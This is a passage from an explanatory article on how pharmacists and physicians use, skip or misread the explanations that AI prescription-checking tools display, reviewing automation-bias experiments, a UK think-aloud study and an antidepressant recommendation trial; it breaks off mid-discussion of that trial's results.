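# How Physicians and Pharmacists Misapply AI Explanations When Checking Prescriptions

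## What an AI prescription check shows and how its reasons can be misused

In prescription screening, a clinician, usually a pharmacist but sometimes a physician, checks that a prescription suits its clinical purpose and the patient's record, then confirms or rejects it. Many clinicians use decision support, which is software that gives an alert, score or recommendation about a particular patient. Some of this software now gives its own verdict, confirm or reject, and shows reasons for it. Researchers call those reasons an explanation, whether they take the form of a bar chart, a few similar past patients or a paragraph of text. Explanations are meant to help clinicians follow the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

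That hope may fail if clinicians skip the explanation or misapply it. Skipping means deciding without properly reading the explanation, while misapplying means reading it but using it wrongly in the decision. Misapplying is harder to spot because the clinician has read the explanation, as the designers wanted.

### Where the check happens

A hospital prescription usually goes through at least two people before the medicine reaches the patient. The prescriber enters the order in an electronic prescribing system, which may show an alert immediately. A pharmacist then reads the order against the record and either approves it or contacts the prescriber. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a South Korean hospital where pharmacists review every medication order this way. The software described there collects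 new orders each hour and lists the doubtful ones on a dashboard.

Community pharmacies can be more flexible about timing. In the British pharmacy program described in Cegedim Healthcare's *Clinical Check*, a pharmacist can do the clinical check up front or deal with the warnings while dispensing. Checking the product is a separate job. The Alberta College of Pharmacy, in Canada, assigns pharmacists to check that the therapy is appropriate and technicians to check that the pharmacy has dispensed what was prescribed.

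The questions in a clinical check are fairly standard. The list in the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *PRP Support Tool Profile Check* (2023) includes duplicate therapy, dose, allergies, contraindications (conditions that rule a drug out), interactions with other drugs and the plan for monitoring. Most of the answers, if they are recorded at all, are in the patient's history. The diagnosis determines whether the patient needs the drug, and it can also determine the dose. Direct oral anticoagulants, a family of blood thinners, are given at different doses for different conditions, and the prescription doesn't always state the condition. Jeong and colleagues' software had to infer it from the record, and its inference matched the pharmacists' notes for 252 of 284 prescriptions.

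Kidney function matters because many drugs leave the body through the kidneys. When kidney function declines, these drugs build up, and a dose that was right last year can become an overdose. Kidney results go out of date because kidney function changes. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *How to approach prescriptions for patients with renal impairment* advises pharmacists to establish the current kidney function of transplant recipients, since it can vary significantly in the same patient.

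Even a complete record needs interpreting. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* describes a child with kidney disease whose doctors had prescribed potassium chloride. The dose and frequency exceeded the usual maximum, so the system raised a high-severity alert. But the specialists had chosen that dose because the child's kidneys were constantly losing potassium into the urine, so the prescription needed to go ahead after a second look.

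### Fixed rules, trained models and language models

That potassium alert came from a fixed rule. The software compared the prescription with a limit someone had written down. Jeong and colleagues' system contains 44 such rules about the patient (age, weight, kidney and liver function, diagnosis) and another 1,129 about drug interactions. A rule-based alert is easy to explain because the rule is the reason for it. Researchers call this a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what actually produced the recommendation. But rules produce too many alerts. Jeong and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode between 62% and 95% of alerts, and at those rates people stop reading them.

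A trained model learns from past prescriptions which patterns go with an outcome chosen by its developers, so it has no written rule to show. The choice of outcome determines what the model predicts. Jeong and colleagues used 75,200 anticoagulant orders from 2020, of which 812 had needed a pharmacist to intervene, for instance because of a dosing error or a duplicated drug. Their model estimates the chance that a pharmacist would need to intervene. It contains no information about which patients later bled, and if the hospital's pharmacists routinely overlooked a hazard, those orders were labeled as fine in the training data.

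The same team combined the model with the rules, so that an order that breaks a rule gets a probability of 1 and every other order gets the model's probability. Over two days in 2024, the combined system flagged 88 of 466 prescriptions at the hospital where the team had developed it. Pharmacists decided that 12 of the 88 needed intervention and found no such case among the prescriptions it had not flagged. The team acknowledges that, with only 12 cases, this is weak evidence about rare errors.

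MedGuard, a commercial system from Taiwan, instead checks whether any diagnosis on the chart justifies the drug. Its developers derived the links between drugs and diagnoses from 1.3 billion insurance prescriptions. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied its use on 438,558 outpatient prescriptions in 2023. It raised alerts on 2.28% of them, far fewer than rule-based systems tend to. Physicians accepted its advice on 57% of the prescriptions with alerts, usually by importing a suggested diagnosis into the chart. An alert may therefore mean that the drug is wrong, or that the drug is suitable but the chart is incomplete, so a clinician who reads every alert as a safety warning has misunderstood what the software checks.

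Language models are AI systems trained on text that can read a record, including its free-text notes, and write advice and reasons in prose. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (2025) proposes a design for cancer pharmacies in which the pharmacist's queue would show a structured summary of a suspected drug reaction, listing the drug, the severity, the dates, the passages in the record that support the suspicion, and possible actions such as reducing the dose. The pharmacist would accept, change or dismiss each suggestion. The quoted passages are useful because the pharmacist can look them up. But the model generates the surrounding prose in the same way as the advice, so the prose can misstate the record. It can also read as a good argument without being a faithful explanation of how the model reached its advice.

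### One prescription, five explanations

Naiseh, Cemiloglu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable recommendations and calibrated trust*, built a mock-up of a tool for confirming or rejecting chemotherapy prescriptions, with five kinds of explanation. The project's research protocol, *Explainable recommendation* (2021), describes the review of 190 papers from which they took the five kinds. An invented case shows how the kinds differ.

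A 72-year-old has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The doctor prescribes the standard dose of a blood thinner that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. Suppose the label calls for a lower dose when kidney clearance, a measure of how much blood the kidneys clean each minute, is below 50 millilitres. The last test, eight months ago, gave 58. The software treats 58 as the current value and recommends "confirm".

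| Kind of explanation | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Local | Kidney clearance 58: +0.30 towards "confirm". Atrial fibrillation on record: +0.22. No interacting drugs: +0.10. Age 72: −0.08. |
| Global | Share of importance across all patients: dose 28%, kidney clearance 24%, other drugs 19%, age 12%, everything else 17%. |
| Counterfactual | The recommendation would change to "reject" if kidney clearance were below 44. |
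| Example-based | Three past patients aged 70 to 75 with similar records. Pharmacists confirmed this prescription for all three. |
| Confidence | 91% confidence in "confirm". |

The local explanation breaks down this one recommendation. A reader may infer that the recorded kidney clearance pushed the model's output towards "confirm" more than anything else in the record did, which makes it the value most worth checking. On kidney function, the chart shows only that the model received a clearance value of 58, not that the patient's kidneys are working well.

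The global explanation, which covers all patients at once, shows that kidney clearance is one of the inputs the model's output depends on most. It doesn't show how much clearance counted for this patient. It also doesn't show whether a high clearance makes "confirm" more or less likely, since the 24% share would be the same either way.

Both charts are examples of feature importance, numbers or bars that show how much each input contributed to a model's output. They describe the model, not what causes harm in the patient. Kidney function declines with age, so the two inputs carry much of the same information, and a model that already has the clearance may gain little from the age. A hurried reader might mistake the small bar for age here as evidence that age hardly matters for this drug. Another model, just as accurate, could give age the larger bar and clearance the smaller one, even though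 the patient's risk of bleeding would be the same.

People over-read charts of this kind. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 members of the British public explanations of a model that predicted disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". With global feature importance, 68% judged the settled statement correctly. The open statement was that raising two of a person's measurements would raise the predicted risk, which the chart cannot show because it doesn't indicate whether a measurement raises or lowers risk. For all four types of explanation in the study, participants did worse on open statements than on settled ones. Even with counterfactuals, where they did best on open statements, only 39% recognised that they could not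 tell. Those who over-read the feature importance chart were more confident than those who didn't.

The participants were lay people, mostly with little or no knowledge of machine learning, so the percentages don't directly measure how pharmacists would perform. But the study used simple models whose explanations were certain to be faithful, so the mistakes came from how people read the explanations, and a more accurate chart would not have prevented them.

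The counterfactual gives the point at which the model's output would change if everything else in the record stayed the same. A clinician can use it to ask whether this patient's kidney function could have fallen from 58 to below 44 in eight months. But the figure of 44 describes the model and is not a guide to safe dosing. The label in this example sets its limit at 50, so for a patient at 47 the software could keep confirming a dose that the label rules out. A counterfactual also does not show that the input it names is the most important one, and that input may be something nobody can change. *Explainable recommendation* gives the example of a counterfactual that would require the doctor to change the patient's age.

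The model's measure of similarity places the three similar patients close to this one. The screen records that pharmacists confirmed their prescriptions. Nobody has shown that these patients did well on the drug, though a reader could easily assume it. They are also similar only on the items that the measure includes. If all three had kidney tests from the week before, they differ from this patient in the most important respect.

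The confidence figure looks the simplest and is probably the part people over-read most. At best, a score of 91% means that about 91 of every 100 recommendations with that score turn out to be right, and only if someone has compared the scores with results. "Right" also depends on the outcome in the training data. For a model like that of Jeong and colleagues, it would mean that no pharmacist needed to step in, and the 91% is not the chance that the drug is safe for this patient.

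None of the five explanations gives the date of the kidney test. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all come from one model and one old test result. A clinician can find the problem by opening the record and solve it by ordering a new blood test. The fault is realistic, because Jeong and colleagues found their own system retrieving outdated laboratory results during a pilot and had to revise some of the rules.

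### Reliance in numbers

Counting correct decisions is part of judging whether an explanation has helped. Suppose software gives 100 recommendations, each either "confirm" or "reject", and 85 are right. A clinician who follows all of them is right 85 times. A clinician who overturns 10 of the wrong recommendations and 5 of the right ones is right 90 times, a net gain of 5.

Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation. The clinician who followed every recommendation did this in all 15 cases where the AI was wrong, and her colleague did it in 5 of them (33%). Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation. The first clinician did this in none of the 85 cases where the AI was right, and her colleague did it in 5 of them (about 6%). The two rates need to be reported separately because it is easy to improve either one by making the other worse. A clinician who rejected every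 recommendation would have no over-reliance but would be right in only 15 of the 100 cases.

The second clinician overturned 15 recommendations. Had she picked them at random, she would on average have overturned about 13 right ones and 2 wrong ones. That would have left her with about 75 correct decisions, well below the 85 she would have had by accepting every recommendation. Overturning recommendations improves the total only when more than half of those overturned are wrong. When the software is right 85% of the time, a clinician cannot reach that share through general suspicion, so she needs some way to tell the doubtful cases from the others.

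Appropriate trust in the software is called calibrated trust. It rises and falls with how likely the software is to be right in the case at hand, so knowing that the software is right 85% of the time overall is not enough. In the kidney example, a calibrated clinician would trust the "confirm" less than usual because the test is old, and would trust it more if a new result came back at 57.

The arithmetic counts all errors equally, although confirming a dangerous dose is generally worse than querying a good prescription. It also doesn't show why clinicians made their decisions. A clinician who agrees with a wrong recommendation may have deferred to the software, or may have made the same mistake unaided. Telling these apart requires a comparison group that works without the software.

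### Automation bias and the case for explanations

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known experiment with such a comparison in this field. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without looking for contrary information. The paper's definition describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the alert replaces the checking it was supposed to support.

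The participants were 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees in Australia, who prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was clearly wrong for that patient. An independent pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious. Each student worked through three patients with correct alerts, three with no alerts and three with incorrect alerts. In the incorrect condition, the system missed the real error and flagged a safe medicine instead. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong. Their instructions were to double-check against a standard drug reference, which they could open from the alert itself, and to believe the reference if the two disagreed.

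Students missed the real error in 49% of scenarios without alerts, 8% with correct alerts, and 78% when the system did not flag the error. Lyell and colleagues call these errors of omission. Errors of commission, in which students left out a safe medicine because of a false alarm, rose from 7% without alerts to 64% with incorrect ones.

The commission figure is the clearer sign of automation bias, since students rarely dropped the safe medicine unless an alert prompted them to. The missing alerts account for only 29 percentage points of the 78% omission figure, because students missed about half of the errors even without the software. Students also showed under-reliance when the alerts were correct, as 8% of errors still got through because students read the warning and overrode it.

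It is uncertain how well these rates apply to working clinicians, and Lyell and colleagues decline to estimate this. The participants were students, most of them new to electronic prescribing, and no patient could be harmed. Surprisingly, interruptions and longer medicine lists made no difference to automation bias. The researchers suspect that their "complex" scenarios were not much harder than the easy ones. The direction of the effect is harder to dismiss because the students served as their own comparison.

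Newer software may make the omission problem worse. In *When Silence Signals Safety*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón (2026) note that some AI systems suppress alerts they rate as low risk, so most orders pass without interruption. They argue that pharmacists may come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that an order is correct. The paper is an editorial and presents no data, but the omission errors in the Australian experiment are consistent with its argument.

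Lyell and colleagues concluded that the key was verification, or how clinicians find out whether the software is correct, and noted that training people about automation bias and prompting them to verify had achieved little. Explanations looked promising because they would put some of the information needed for verification on the screen at the moment of decision. Also, a system that only raises alerts shows nothing when it misses an error, whereas a tool that gives reasons for each "confirm" at least shows which facts the verdict rests on, such as a kidney clearance of 58.

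The experiment already gave some reason for caution. Each alert stated the type of problem and then gave specific details. Students who obeyed a false alarm had these details in front of them, and a reference that contradicted the alarm was one click away. Naiseh and colleagues observe that work on explanations has often assumed that people would engage with each one and use what it contains. When the researchers watched clinicians check prescriptions, some skipped the explanations and others misapplied them.

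## Sixteen UK clinicians screening cancer prescriptions

Naiseh and colleagues observed 16 clinicians from three UK hospitals, 12 of them pharmacists and 4 of them doctors. All had volunteered in response to emailed invitations and often used decision support at work. Three quarters had no more than ten years' experience. The results were published in the magazine *Computer* in October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT was released, so the explanations were charts, percentages, past cases and one-line statements, without the fluent prose that a language model would now add.

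There is some doubt about the professions of the 16 participants. *Explainable recommendation*, the companion paper, seems to describe the same people, because the participant numbers and quotations match, but it lists eight doctors and eight pharmacists. The study therefore can't support a comparison between the two professions.

### Ten prescriptions, thinking aloud

The researchers modelled their mock-up on screens the participants already knew from work. Clicking on a prescription opened the patient's profile, the AI's recommendation to confirm or reject the prescription, and an explanation. A medical oncologist helped write the cases, which were invented and deliberately not easy. The sixteen clinicians each worked through ten cases, making 160 decisions in all. Each of the five kinds of explanation (local, global, counterfactual, example-based and confidence) appeared in two of a clinician's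 cases, one where the AI's recommendation was right and one where it was wrong.

The researchers told participants that the study was about how practitioners use AI tools and mentioned in passing that the tool could give reasons. They revealed the full purpose only at the end, because people read more carefully when they know that someone is studying how they read. Participants thought aloud as they worked, while a researcher recorded them and took notes. In an interview afterwards, they had to explain the AI's recommendations in their own words and say what they would have done in their own clinic. Each session took 50 to 60 minutes, which left at most six minutes per prescription.

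*C-XAI* (Naiseh, 2021), the doctoral thesis that contains the study, illustrates the screening work with a sample case from a related experiment. A 74-year-old woman with advanced breast cancer takes palbociclib for three weeks out of every four. The drug lowers her neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection, so staff check her blood before each new cycle. Before the second cycle her count is 0.6 billion per litre, and staff delay treatment for a week until it reaches 1.0. Before the third it is 0.6 again, and because this is her second delay, staff also cut the dose from 125 mg to 100 mg. By the tenth cycle her blood results are fine but she is badly fatigued, and staff reduce the dose to 75 mg. To make these decisions correctly, a screener needs the blood results, the history of earlier delays and the patient's own account of how she feels.

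iQ HealthTech, a company that makes software for prescribing chemotherapy, partly funded the study. It would presumably have welcomed a finding that explanations work, but the study did not find that they do.

### How often the explanations were of use

The researchers classified each of the 160 encounters with an explanation as applying, skipping or misapplying it. Participants applied the explanation in 46% of encounters and skipped or misapplied it in the other 54%.

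These percentages come from 160 encounters with explanations, ten for each of 16 clinicians. If 160 different clinicians had each encountered one explanation, the margin of error around the 46% would be about 8 percentage points either way. But a pharmacist who dislikes charts may skip most of them, so her tenth encounter would add little to the first. If the correlation between one person's encounters were 0.3, which is a guess, the 160 encounters would carry about as much information as 43 independent ones, and the margin would grow to about 15 points.

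Applying an explanation correctly is also different from making the right decision. A clinician can understand why the model recommended "confirm" and still confirm a bad prescription, or ignore the explanation and reach the right answer from the patient's record. Naiseh and colleagues argue that skipping and misapplying explanations were the main source of misplaced trust, and so of wrong decisions, but they don't report how many decisions were right or wrong.

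The researchers kept only the errors that appeared with all five kinds of explanation and across the scenarios. This was a sensible precaution against blaming clinicians for one badly drawn chart, but it means the study cannot show which kind of explanation people misuse most. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues studied that question with 41 practitioners in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*.

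### Why participants skipped

Some participants who skipped an explanation had evidently glanced at it first. According to *Explainable recommendation*, one participant skipped a local and a counterfactual explanation but still recalled the gist of both. Another skipped a global explanation and could not remember it afterwards.

The researchers found five reasons. Some participants lacked curiosity, like the pharmacist who did not expect to learn anything new from the explanation. Some saw the explanation as an obstacle to finishing the task. Some found it redundant, and some found it too complex to be worth the time. The fifth reason was lack of context, meaning that participants could not connect the explanation with everyday practice.

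The evidence for lack of curiosity is the weakest. The researchers inferred it from participants falling silent when an explanation contained many items, but people also fall silent when they are concentrating.

The complaint about obstacles was partly a prediction about everyday practice. One participant liked the explanations but thought that doctors and pharmacists were too busy to check every decision against one, and another could not see how they would work in everyday screening. But participants skipped explanations even in the study, where nobody had a queue of patients waiting. Time pressure probably makes skipping more common, but it can't be the only cause.

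One pharmacist found some of the explanations redundant, objecting that factors on the screen were "just simple rules". For a drug like palbociclib, she had a point. *Explainability design patterns in clinical decision support systems*, Naiseh's plan for the doctoral project, describes the palbociclib screening tool as a rule-based system. If a neutrophil count below 1.0 means that the next cycle waits, a bar showing that the count pushed the model 0.31 towards "reject" indirectly tells a pharmacist what she already knows.

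Length was the aspect of complexity that mattered most. One participant ignored a global explanation but read a counterfactual one, which is much shorter. Another usually looked at only the first three or four values. That works tolerably well if the chart lists the largest values first, but in another order the blood count may be ninth, where this participant would usually miss it.

The participant who complained about context was looking at a counterfactual explanation, according to which the prescription would have gone through if the patient had been 50. He called this irrational, since nobody can change a patient's age, and said he had expected something like a blood test. The explanation was useless as advice on what to do next, but it showed that the model's output depended on age, and a clinician could have asked whether age should matter that much for this drug. By dismissing it,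 he may have missed a chance to catch a bad recommendation.

Skipping an explanation did not always do harm. A pharmacist who sees a neutrophil count of 0.6 in the record knows that the cycle has to wait, and a chart would not change her decision. Skipping does harm when the explanation contains something that would have changed the decision, but the clinician has to read it to find out.

### Misinterpretation: the blood tests and the 44%

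The researchers divided misapplication into five forms, of which plain misinterpretation is the easiest to recognise. One participant saw a global explanation that gave blood tests a high weight and asked, "So shall we screen all prescriptions only on blood results?" He decided that the tool was biased and trusted it less. He is a pharmacist in the *Computer* article and a doctor in the companion paper. Naiseh quotes another participant who drew much the same conclusion from a global explanation.

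Other checks can still be necessary when blood results have a high global weight. Suppose pharmacists should reject 200 of 1,000 prescriptions, 150 because of a low blood count and 50 for other reasons, such as liver disease or an interacting drug. A model that catches all 200 will depend mostly on blood results, so its global chart will have a tall bar for them. A pharmacist who checked only blood results would miss the 50 prescriptions with other problems.

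The same pattern appears within a single patient, the woman on palbociclib. At her second and third cycles, the decision depended on her blood count. At the tenth, her count was adequate, and a clinician who checked only that would have approved another 100 mg when she needed 75 mg.

His worry may still have been reasonable. A model can give blood results so much weight that it ignores everything else, which would be a serious fault. But he couldn't detect this from the global chart, because a good model and a faulty one may give blood tests the same weight. He would have had to check whether the tool rejected prescriptions for patients who had normal blood results but some other problem. To judge the prescription in front of him, he needed the patient's record or a local explanation.

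Another participant made the reverse mistake, suspecting bias after seeing a local explanation because most decisions would apparently depend on tumour size. Tumour size may have dominated the result for that one patient but had very little effect on the result for the next.

The other well-known remark came from a pharmacist looking at a confidence explanation, who said, "44% certainty in a diagnosis is a good value." The tool had only two possible answers, confirm and reject. If the figure was calibrated, 44 out of 100 recommendations with that score would be right, and a pharmacist who did the opposite of what the tool recommended would be right the other 56 times.

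Her word "diagnosis" may explain what went wrong. Doctors making a diagnosis often choose among many candidates. If a model gives pneumonia 44%, heart failure 20%, and divides the remaining 36% among six other conditions, it makes sense to investigate pneumonia first. A doctor could then reasonably call 44% a good value, even though the patient is more likely than not to have something else. Naiseh and colleagues think participants relied on what they already knew to interpret the explanations, and applying a standard from diagnosis would fit that account.

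The 44% figure is odd, though, because a model that picks the likelier of two answers always has at least 50% confidence in its choice. In a working tool, 44% would have to mean something else, and might be the chance that the prescription is unsuitable. Such a tool could reject prescriptions well before that chance reaches one half, because missing an error does more harm than raising an unnecessary query. If a missed error is ten times as bad as an unnecessary query, it makes sense to reject whenever the chance of a problem is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A 44% chance would then be a strong reason to stop the prescription. So the pharmacist could have been wrong about the certainty but still right to follow the recommendation, depending on what the percentage measured.

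The thesis also records her asking what it means for a patient's age to have a 35% influence on the AI's decision, and how to interpret that for the patient at hand. Naiseh also classifies this as misinterpretation. That seems harsh, because the clinician noticed that she did not understand the number and said so.

### Mistrust, which was often a good question

Some participants read the explanation and did not believe it. "I am wondering if an experienced pharmacist has looked at this before," one said. Another, shown a local explanation, wanted to know which hospital it covered and said the answer could completely change her opinion of it. The thesis also reports that one participant could not judge an explanation without knowing whether it was up to date. Another said staff occasionally get emails about newly recognised treatments for breast cancer, and wanted to be sure the system included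 these treatments.

The researchers count all this as misapplying, but a careful clinician ought to ask these questions. The South Korean anticoagulant model learned from one hospital's pharmacists, and pharmacists elsewhere might question different orders. A model trained before a treatment became standard may reject it just because it is new.

Clinicians in other studies have wanted to know the same things. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes research in which pathologists asked what data a tool had learned from and how cautious its decisions were, and in which practitioners asked how recent the model was. Even *Explainable recommendation* attributes the participants' distrust to a lack of transparency about the data's origin. If so, at least part of the fault lay with the screen, which did not show where the data came from.

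Mistrust is an error when the clinician's unanswered question about the AI has no bearing on the case. A neutrophil count of 0.6 warrants a delay whichever hospital supplied the training data, so a clinician who rejects that advice because its origins are unclear is under-relying on the AI. To calibrate their trust, clinicians need some sense of which doubts matter for which prescription.

Distrusting the software was also less risky in this study than it usually would be. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a participant who overturned some at random would, on average, have been as accurate as one who accepted them all. With more accurate software, overturning recommendations at random would reduce accuracy.

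### Confirmatory search and rushed understanding

A pharmacist looking at an example-based explanation said she would "look for the examples that I've already experienced in the past". The researchers call this confirmatory search, meaning she read selectively to find support for what she already thought. Other participants did the same and ended up more confident in their first impressions than they had reason to be.

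Suppose the tool shows a clinician five similar patients, and pharmacists had confirmed the prescription for three of them and rejected it for two. If she reads only the three confirmed cases, which remind her of patients she has treated successfully, she will feel reassured. The two rejections would be more useful, because one of those patients may share something with the current patient that she has overlooked. If neither does, she has a better reason to confirm the prescription than she had before.

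Familiar cases are useful because a clinician may remember how those patients got on, which the screen may not show. But the cases she remembers aren't a representative sample, so starting from one is reasonable as long as she goes on to the others.

It is also unclear whether participants were confirming their own first impressions or ones they got from the tool. The mock-up displayed the recommendation with the patient's profile, so a clinician could easily have taken her initial view from the tool and then searched the explanation for reasons to keep it. Later research makes this more plausible. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. Their deference was particularly strong when they saw language-model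 explanations first.

The evidence for rushed understanding is stronger than for the other forms because the interviewers could test it. The pharmacist who preferred familiar examples said she could often predict how the AI worked after reading the explanations for the first two cases. Another participant was confident he could tell how it worked. When the interviewers asked about details and conclusions, neither could answer. Xuan and colleagues had found similar overconfidence among lay readers.

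Two explanations are too few to learn how a model works. Suppose the tool confirms a prescription for a patient with a neutrophil count of 1.2 and rejects one for a patient with a count of 0.7. The model's cut-off could be anywhere between the two figures, or it may have no such cut-off and have rejected the second prescription because of the patient's liver disease. A pharmacist who concludes that the tool rejects counts below 1.0 has supplied that rule from her own training. She will then struggle to notice when the model does something else, which is when she needs to step in.

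Naiseh and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have contributed, since incomplete explanations give readers little chance to discover what they haven't understood. A clinician could check her understanding by guessing the recommendation for the next patient before looking at it, and learn from her wrong guesses.

### Habit

As the session went on, participants took less interest in the details of the explanations and eventually overlooked them. The pharmacist who had thought she could predict the AI after two cases said, "I think this is similar to the previous explanation." The researchers treat this as habit formation and list it as the fifth form of misapplying.

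By their own description, it looks more like skipping. Someone who overlooks an explanation because it resembles the last one has decided without properly reading it. This is also close to the complaint about redundancy. Ten prescriptions in under an hour leaves little time to form a habit, and hers is the only remark under this heading in the thesis.

She may also have been right about the similarity. A global chart stays the same for every prescription until the developers change the model, so rereading it is a waste of effort. But a local explanation applies to a single prescription, so its resemblance to an earlier one can mislead the reader.

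For example, the woman on palbociclib needed blood tests only every three months once her treatment was stable, so staff correctly dispensed her eighth and ninth cycles using the results from the start of the seventh. She needed a new test for the tenth. If the software had kept using the old neutrophil count, its local explanation would have looked almost the same as the previous two, with the same reassuring bar for neutrophils, but the count would have been out of date. A clinician who had stopped reading the explanations at the ninth cycle would have missed this, as would one who read the bar but didn't check the test date.

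### Weaknesses in the coding and the sample

Naiseh did most of the coding himself, and his co-authors reviewed it in meetings. That is common in small qualitative studies, but it matters here because the categories overlap so much. The thesis lists the remark about tumour size under lack of context, a reason for skipping explanations, although the participant had plainly read the explanation and misunderstood it. Under confirmatory search, it includes a participant who liked past cases because they let him ask a range of questions about prognosis and treatment, which sounds more like open-mindedness than a search for confirmation. Under rushed understanding, it includes someone who merely found a local explanation easier to read when it grouped the patient's history into one value.

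Another team might have sorted the same recordings differently. If it had counted sensible questions about the data as proper use of the explanation, the share of encounters in which participants applied the explanation would have been higher than 46%. Counting habit as skipping would not have changed that share, but it would have attributed more of the problem to inattention and less to misunderstanding. A clearer chart doesn't help people who aren't looking at it, so this classification affects the choice of remedy.

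One pharmacist supplied the main quotation for three of the five forms of misapplying: confirmatory search, rushed understanding and habit. The researchers stopped recruiting when new interviews no longer produced new themes, which suggests they had found most of the themes in this group. But this doesn't show how common each error is among pharmacists in general, or even whether most of the 16 participants made it.

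The artificial setting may have made clinicians' use of explanations look worse in some ways and better in others. Participants often said that in practice they would talk to a colleague or see the patient before deciding, but the study allowed neither. A pharmacist who doubts an explanation at work can telephone the prescriber, so what the researchers recorded as mistrust might have led to a useful query in a hospital. On the other hand, no patient could come to harm, and participants were asked to think aloud with a researcher in the room. Most people would read more carefully under those conditions than at the end of a shift, so the study may understate how often clinicians skip explanations. Thinking aloud also misses what experienced clinicians do without putting it into words, a limitation the researchers acknowledge and tried to make up for in the interviews.

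The study's largest gap is that it did not measure how much each error reduced the accuracy of the decisions. It also had no group working without explanations, so it cannot show whether these clinicians would have done better or worse with the recommendation alone. Because each of the 160 recommendations was known to be right or wrong, the researchers could have partly answered this by checking whether participants decided better when they applied an explanation than when they skipped or misapplied it. But with about 74 encounters in one category and 86 in the other, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more, and the difference would have had to be even larger if each person's ten decisions were similar.

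## Experiments comparing kinds of explanation

To fill the gap left by the think-aloud sessions, researchers have to show clinicians similar cases with and without explanations and compare their decisions. The results depend heavily on whether researchers measure agreement with the software or accuracy. If an explanation persuades clinicians to accept ten more recommendations out of every hundred, agreement rises by ten percentage points, but accuracy rises only if those ten recommendations were right and falls if they were wrong. To measure accuracy, researchers need to know the right answer to each case, which in medicine somebody first has to decide.

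### Choosing an antidepressant

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 220 American clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Almost nine in ten were psychiatrists, and the typical participant had prescribed antidepressants for about ten years. They took part online in August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

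Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios. Every patient had already tried one antidepressant without success, and had one condition that counted against certain drugs and another that did not affect the choice. Five scenarios came without a recommendation. In the other 12, the screen listed five drugs with the recommended one at the top, and gave each drug a predicted chance that the patient would still be taking it after three months. The researchers wrote these recommendations themselves instead of using a real model, and made eight of them right and four wrong.

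To judge participants' choices, the researchers had five academic specialists in psychiatric drugs rate 24 antidepressants for each patient, giving 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a worst one. Participants received the most common of the five ratings for the drug they chose. One of the wrong recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Venlafaxine can raise blood pressure, but a hurried prescriber might well accept it because it is a common next step when a first antidepressant has failed.

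Jacobs and colleagues measured correctness as agreement with five specialists from the northeastern United States. Working alone, the clinicians averaged 0.357, which is below the score for a fair choice. Psychiatrists may choose antidepressants badly, but the specialists may also have held firmer views than the evidence supports, in a field where a third of patients are still not in remission after trying up to four treatments.

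When shown recommendations, the clinicians scored 0.356 on average. The simulated system alone would have scored 0.667, but the researchers set that figure by making two thirds of its recommendations correct, so it is not evidence of how well real AI performs. The clinicians could have nearly doubled their score by accepting every recommendation.

Clinicians scored 0.384 when the recommendation was right, which is not reliably better than the baseline of 0.357, and 0.299 when it was wrong, which is reliably worse. Their average did not change because there were two right recommendations for every wrong one, so the small gain offset the larger loss. If the software had been right nine times out of ten and clinicians had reacted the same way, they would have averaged about 0.376. More accurate software would not have helped them much, because they rarely took its recommendation when it was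 right.

By a rough calculation, right recommendations changed about 4 decisions in 100, and wrong ones changed about 16. These estimates come from the rise in average score from 0.357 to 0.384 with right recommendations and the fall to 0.299 with wrong ones. They assume that the clinicians who switched to the recommended drug would otherwise have scored about average, and they are only a guide, since clinicians could also pick another drug from the list of five. But they suggest that under-reliance was the bigger problem in this experiment, even though over-reliance has received more attention.

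Some of that independence may come from the study's design. Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as the work of a different model, so that participants could not form a view of how accurate "the AI" was. That makes sense for studying each reaction separately, but hospital staff would use one system and get to know it. The 17 scenarios were also based on only five patients, with new names and ages each time. A psychiatrist who had already picked a drug for the man with heart disease may simply have picked it again, regardless of the recommendation. Both features would make recommendations and explanations look less influential than they are in practice.

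### Did the reasons make the wrong recommendations worse?

The 12 recommendations came with one of four conditions. The first had no explanation. The second was a placebo, a line of text saying that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes, which looks like a reason but contains nothing a clinician could use. The third was a local, feature-based explanation that named four items in the patient's history. The fourth gave prescribing rules of thumb from two specialists, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep.

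| Explanation | Score with a right recommendation | Score with a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

None of the explanations made a reliable difference when the recommendation was right. When it was wrong, the lowest score in the experiment, 0.262, occurred with the feature-based explanation. Jacobs and colleagues took this result, the one people tend to cite, as a sign that explanations can worsen over-reliance.

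I would be wrong to read the table that way without checking what the 0.262 was compared with.

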